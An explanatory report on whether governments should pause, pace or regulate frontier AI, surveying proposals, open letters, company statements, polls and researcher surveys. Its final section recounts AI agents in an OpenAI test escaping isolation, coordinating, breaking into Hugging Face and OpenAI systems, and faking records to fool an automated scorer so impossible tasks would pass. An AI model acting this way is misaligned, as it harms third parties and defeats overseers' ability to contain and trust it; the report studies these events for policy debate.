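# Should governments regulate AI now? The calls for a pause and the evidence for and against them

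## What a pause, a slowdown and regulation of AI would each mean

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, writing code or operating a computer, while most older AI software did one job. Since 2023, scientists and campaign groups have called for the development of these models to slow down or stop temporarily, and in 2026 the heads and staff of leading AI companies did the same. Many of them want governments to make this happen.

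Their main worry is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity does not survive or never recovers. Opponents reply that AI will do far more good than harm, that companies have enough reason to make it safe, or that if some countries stopped, others would take the lead. The proposals differ considerably, so an argument that defeats one may not apply to another.

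### How companies make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap in practice. Regulation, meaning binding rules that a government makes and enforces, can apply at any stage but works better at some than at others.

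Developers first gather huge numbers of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They then use this data to pre-train a model, which is a network of simple processing units whose connections each have a strength, or "weight". During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in operations or chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute, data and skilled staff needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

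That expense makes pre-training the easiest stage to regulate, because few companies can afford it and an inspector can count chips. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of computation. Most researchers at the time considered computation a good proxy for a model's power. A government could also step in before training starts. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI safety, though companies could still train new models in existing ones.

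Post-training, in which a company refines the raw model, is harder to regulate. The company either trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training and more human labour. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A law that counts only pre-training compute would miss those gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that regulators could regulate lightly and deal with a few rich companies while progress came from pre-training, but that the newer methods bring in more developers with more varied approaches.

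Developers test a model repeatedly during post-training, and a law could require outsiders to test it too, or forbid the release of a model that fails. After testing their new models in 2025, several companies could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies, rather than a regulator, decided to release them with extra safeguards. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and they have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

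The company then adds filters, web access and other tools to turn the model into a product, and releases it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet, so the company can withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or change it. Nobody can recall the copies, so any rule on the model itself has to take effect before release. After release, a law can still require companies to report incidents or restrict particular uses. Companies tend to put safeguards at several of these stages in case one fails, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

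Companies also use models internally, sometimes before releasing them to the public. This has become important because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the research directions. A law that applied to models only once they were released to the public would not cover this internal use.

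### Four proposals compared

Anthropic wrote in the same piece that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The four main proposals differ on much the same questions.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on safety and disclosure | Only conduct that breaks the rules | Training, release and use, at the speed companies choose | Lawmakers and regulators | No end date; lawmakers can amend or repeal them |
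| Pacing | Growth in capabilities faster than an agreed limit | Training, research and use | Companies at first, then companies with government support, then governments together | No fixed date; limits move as safety work catches up |
| Temporary pause | Training or release of models beyond a stated level | Use and refinement of existing models, and other AI research | Companies by agreement, or governments if companies do not act | A date, or a condition such as a working regulator |
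| Ban on superintelligent AI | Development of AI beyond a stated level of ability compared with people | AI below that level | Governments | Nothing in one version; scientific consensus and public support in another |

Rules on safety and disclosure are the mildest of the four, since a company that obeys them can keep building stronger models as fast as it likes. They are also the only ones already in force to any extent. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models, and a few jurisdictions, including several US states, have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. The sponsors of three of the state laws defended them in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly.

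Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as resident supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies took a similar position in a statement of July 2026. They asked for the tools to steer the speed of development but did not ask for a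 stop (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

OpenAI's version, from November 2026, would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. *People must remain in control of the future*, in which OpenAI argued for these limits, also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Limiting either the rate of progress or AI's lead over human ability requires a measure of capability that all the companies accept, which is harder to agree on than a plain stop.

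A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training or releasing models beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Other pauses depend on a condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, ties the halt to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed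 US government sites*. OpenAI itself chose the trigger for the pause and the condition for ending it, and also decided whether it had met that condition.

None of these pauses would switch off the AI that people already use. The Future of Life Institute said its proposal did not mean banning systems already on the market or halting AI research in general, and the letter's signatories wanted companies to spend the time making existing models safer and more accurate. A hospital or software firm that relied on GPT-4 would have kept it. A training pause would also not directly reduce the harms that existing models cause, such as fraud or bias in products already on sale.

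The strictest proposal is a ban on superintelligent AI, and what it would prohibit depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a much broader definition. It would cover any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly find that some existing models already qualify. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill also differ on some details. In their summary, a new federal agency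 supervises the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems with those abilities among the things the bill would ban.

The same bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models, whereas the ban would be permanent. Someone could support either one without the other.

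If rivals agree to slow or stop AI development, each also needs a way to verify that the others are complying. Anthropic considers this much harder for AI than for earlier weapons treaties, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

### Two meanings of the economic claim

"The economic gains outweigh the risks" is a common reply to all of these proposals, and people mean two different things by it.

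One argument against a pause is that society as a whole stands to gain more from fast AI development than it stands to lose. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who pioneered work on deep learning, argued along these lines against the 2023 letter. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and said AI was helping people in education, healthcare and food, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Amodei now wants to slow down, but he too expects large benefits and believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and those who want the delay have to show that it prevents something worse.

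The benefits lost to delay are an argument against a pause, but they are often overstated. Existing models would stay in use, so the only loss would be what stronger models would have added in the meantime. Ng's examples were of AI that was already helping people, which the pause proposed in the letter would not have affected. Anthropic expects major changes to the economy even if model capabilities froze at the level of mid-2026, since most organisations have barely begun to use what exists. Its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of work on important systems. The loss from delay is still real, and it is hard to estimate because nobody can list the uses of a model that does not exist yet. The argument is also much weaker against safety tests and disclosure, which need not delay a new model by much.

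The other meaning describes companies and governments letting the prospect of gain override caution. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment are at stake, and competition is so fierce that no leading company will risk easing off alone, according to the news agency AFP in Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by racing whether or not the others do, so they all race. A company that releases a model early also keeps the revenue, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

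Governments can reason the same way. Condon reported that in September 2026 President Donald Trump refused to put "brakes" on American AI, arguing that the United States was leading China and would keep its lead.

If this description is accurate, it supports regulation, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, suspects that AI companies want a slowdown partly because they face huge liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. If so, the profit motive already gives them a reason to be careful. And where a government is itself competing in the race, calling on it to regulate achieves little without some agreement between countries.

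AI's benefits to society may far outweigh its drawbacks, and the companies building it may still take more risk than society would choose. Someone who believes both could consistently oppose a pause and support strict safety rules.

### What the evidence has to settle

The choice among the four proposals depends first on the size of the risks and the gains. Even a short pause is hard to justify if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, but disclosure rules look too weak if it is substantial. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public unprotected.

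Deciding who should restrain AI development takes more than good estimates of its risks and benefits. Legislation adds little if companies can restrain themselves through promises, liability and outside evaluators. Otherwise, it matters whether governments can make them do so. That may be difficult, because it is hard to write a threshold that will still fit the technology a year later, and because governments want the economic growth.

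Restraint might not help if only some countries practise it. Anthropic says that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown which merely lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

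## Who called for a pause or slowdown, and the reasons they gave

Since 2021 UN officials, scientists, campaigners and finally AI companies have asked for some part of AI development to stop or slow down. Some of them have worked with models that outsiders cannot examine, and some stand to gain money or influence if the public believes them, so it matters who asked, what they asked for and why.

### Calls from outside the companies

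In 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made an early request for a pause. In a report on privacy, she recommended that governments halt the sale and use of AI systems that put human rights at high risk "unless and until adequate safeguards" existed, and ban any that could not comply with human rights law. She also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, such as the use of cameras to identify passers-by from their faces. The moratorium would last at least until authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination.

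Bachelet cited harms she considered already present. Companies and governments were collecting and sharing personal data with little transparency, and AI systems using those data affected policing, recruitment, access to public services and the information people saw. Her recommendation had the authority of a UN office but did not bind any government. It also covered the sale and use of AI systems rather than their training, so developers could have kept building larger models.

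The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt on training models stronger than GPT-4. The halt had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the companies did not act, according to the text quoted by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2023). Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

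More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time the press reported it, and more than 30,000 had signed within six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The institute said its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several non-profit groups and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Someone maliciously added false names before the institute tightened its checks, and the institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter. The total is evidence that many people shared the worry, but it doesn't measure how common the worry was among AI researchers.

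The letter's signatories described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could control (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, listed the risks that motivated the letter in *The Pause Letter* (2024): misinformation and impersonation, mass job losses, help for terrorists seeking biological or chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power. The evidence at the time consisted of small warning signs. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA for it.

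No company paused, and Aguirre wrote that, if anything, they had sped up. Within a year of the letter, though, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since European lawmakers were already negotiating their act when the letter appeared.

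Two months after the letter, company leaders warned about the danger but did not ask for a pause. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, with conditions but no time limit. The institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The stated reasons included job losses, threats to civil liberties, national security risks and human extinction.

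The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists first signatories including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. A retired military officer or a member of the royal family has no special knowledge of whether anyone can control superintelligence, so the range of signatories is better evidence of political support than of danger.

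The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The companies kept working towards superintelligence, and about eleven months later Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to outlaw it.

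### Calls from inside the companies

By the summer of 2026, many of the people asking for a slowdown were building the models. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 names, though The Decoder counted over 1,200. They include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several Anthropic co-founders, and senior staff at Google.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, because the world may need "the option to buy time". A government could grant this request in full without slowing AI research.

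Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and their views differed widely. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination and wanted companies to begin designing it before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive.

Their shared reason was much more specific than those in the 2023 letter. They said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

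A more immediate cause for alarm came a week before the statement, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The employees did not mention the breakout in their statement, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that it was fuelling long-term questions and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. On a visit to Congress that week, Altman said he would support legislation to slow AI development, a change of position for OpenAI that Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked to the breakout.

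Dario Amodei gave both reasons in September. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had described political institutions as very slow, and thought it would be enough for policy to speed up. By September he wanted AI to slow down as well. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

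That forecast is his own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. But unlike the 2023 signatories, he could point to a real case in which AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the idea "made little sense" when nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models extremely valuable for safety research, and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

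His argument is fairly convincing about laboratory research but less so about government. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute said it hoped companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely and governments would use it to start tracking large pools of computing power. It admitted that this would take longer than six months. None of that work required more capable models. If governments had finished their part by 2026, they would already have some of the systems for pacing AI development that Amodei now wants them to build.

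Three days before Amodei's essay was widely reported, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and called for international standards on when development should "slow or stop". He gave much the same grounds as Amodei, that AI was already accelerating parts of AI research, though he said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also tied the request to the company's rogue agents. OpenAI endorsed four California bills at the same time, including some it had previously declined to support.

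Altman has since said that pacing does not mean stopping. He wrote that AI progress will remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September (Forsdick, *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'*, 2026).

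None of these executives wants a full stop. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

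Some people who share Amodei's fears think his proposal falls well short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

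Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right, a year or two of careful work might be enough, and the United States could perhaps slow down alone for that long without losing its lead. If it takes longer, as Lifland expects, a national slowdown would use up that lead before the problem was solved.

Staff at the companies have been more pessimistic than their employers have been in public. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither was acting responsibly. Forsdick also reported his claim that people building AI, himself included, sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. In late November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest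 internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small share of the two workforces. Anonymous sources also choose whether to talk to a reporter, and worried employees have more reason to do so than contented ones. Still, these sources have seen models that outsiders cannot test. Governments could check their claims by sending in evaluators with the same access.

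### Do the companies gain from alarm?

Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, since a model powerful enough to threaten civilisation is presumably worth paying for. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would love to see a global agreement to slow AI. But in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he advised some scepticism because "tech oligarchs" might be promoting the story for marketing and to keep out competitors.

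Marketing is a less plausible motive for OpenAI's admission that its own models had hacked another company than for vague warnings about future superintelligence, because the admission invites lawsuits and makes customers nervous. Marketing also cannot explain why academics such as Bengio and Russell gave similar warnings in 2023, when the companies were not asking to slow down. Employees who tell reporters that a product should not go on sale do little to help sell it, although many presumably own shares.

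The charge that companies want to shut out rivals is harder to dismiss. Safety rules add costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic named Kimura, who warned that the monitoring and staffing requirements OpenAI proposed in California could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI itself once made a similar argument. Mistral, a French AI company, accused its American rivals of using fear to "consolidate their market position".

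Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to the handful of rich laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups or small developers. That would protect most small companies. A company like Mistral that tried to catch up would get less protection, because it would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

A slowdown could also keep the current leaders in AI ahead. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said he could clearly see the "self-interest" of leading companies in asking everyone else to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as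 reassurance, but to the French government it must look much like the self-interest Lescure criticized.

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. In its defense, the company committed itself to embedded evaluators before any rival had to accept them, and he says it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The commitment to evaluators is more persuasive because outsiders can see whether the company lets them in, whereas the evidence for the lost revenue is mostly his own account.

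The critics and campaigners have interests too. Mistral competes with the companies it accuses, and France wants its own AI industry to grow. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute when Musk signed the 2023 letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Musk also founded an AI company that year.

A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check their claims independently, and an even better reason not to let them set the limits. Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. On that view, a company's request for regulation is welcome, but a regulator should write the rules.

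### The objection about present harms

The 2023 letter also drew criticism from researchers who study how AI affects people now. The institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, and four of its authors responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

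They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that distracted from the people who build AI systems. They argued that those people, not the systems, are accountable. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted to give a say to the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders and the workers who filter disturbing outputs. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

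The Future of Life Institute replied that it also found these harms "deeply concerning", and that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future dangers. It listed laws and standards it had supported, including the EU AI Act. These examples defend the institute's record more than the letter, since a pause in training alone would have done little for the workers and artists whom Gebru and colleagues had in mind. Bachelet's moratorium on the sale and use of dangerous systems comes closer to what they wanted.

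Critics also argued that attention is limited, so fear of a distant catastrophe would crowd out action on current problems. Neither Gebru and colleagues nor the institute offered evidence about whether this happens. The two camps do overlap in their requests to lawmakers, because disclosure rules and independent audits are useful against both bias and loss of control.

Gebru and colleagues called the dangers of powerful AI "imaginary", which is difficult to say about agents that have since broken into a real company's systems. But their point about accountability applies well to that incident. Because OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, it makes more sense to hold OpenAI responsible than the software.

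### What polls and surveys found

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. The respondents came from a panel designed to represent the country, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

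About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could rate all of these as important, so the answers do not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

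CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause.

In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The same share told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, but that question was about the current speed of all AI, while the institute's was about a condition for building something that did not exist. It is easy to agree that a product should be safe first, and the institute's summary of the result mentions no drawback of waiting, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. A question that included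 one would probably get less support.

Campaigners can also overstate results. The same poll found that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone else as an opponent of the race. Some of them may have wanted only a few more rules or had no opinion. The finding that 73% favoured robust regulation is a safer basis for claims about what the public wants.

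Signatures and poll answers do not measure how dangerous AI is. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% can sign the same letter or choose the same answer, since both may think the risk is too high. Large numbers also add little evidence when most people rely on the same few news stories, as would happen if a million people became worried after reading about the Hugging Face incident.

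In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the best-known attempt to collect probability estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% nevertheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that safety research deserved a higher priority.

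Those answers are dated, because the researchers gave them before AI could do much AI research or had broken out of a test environment. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The wording of questions also affected experts' answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although that is only one of the ways it could happen. Respondents also gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116.

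## What incidents and tests show about the risks

The researchers in those surveys were guessing about systems that mostly did not exist yet. By 2026 there was more direct evidence from incidents and controlled tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out a task on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Without being told to by any human, some of them got around both restrictions, began working together and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

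Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

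Hugging Face said the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The company recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. But Wijk and colleagues date the attack proper to 11 July, and found that it was winding down by the 12th. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster there. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

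The known harm was limited. According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed to concern test material, internal passwords and keys, one database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that users had received altered software, which would have been much more serious because so many developers download software from the company. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

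The agents had a small goal. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents had already found the answers illegitimately, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

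Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, then took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI also found some agents that refused. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, all small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was about the scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

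The investigators openly acknowledged the limits of their work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier trouble during training and the later attack on its own network. It could also remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol read records far too long for three people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, so the counts of agents involved are fairly reliable. Their account of the agents' motives relies more on the model's summaries.

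### A warning or a contained failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". These agents broke into a real company over something as trivial as a test score, and more capable agents with the same faults could do great damage. OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The managers who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

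There is also a good case for treating it as a contained failure at one company. Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were running without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. When the company repeated the hacking tasks with the ordinary ChatGPT setup, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this view, OpenAI needed to use the safeguards it already had, and the incident falls well short of justifying a halt to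 training models.

OpenAI made both estimates itself, and the second is for the monitoring system it had in August, after it had studied the attack. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some cases when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Luck may have helped too. In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had picked out as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day.

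The problem does not appear to be limited to one company. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 over this incident.

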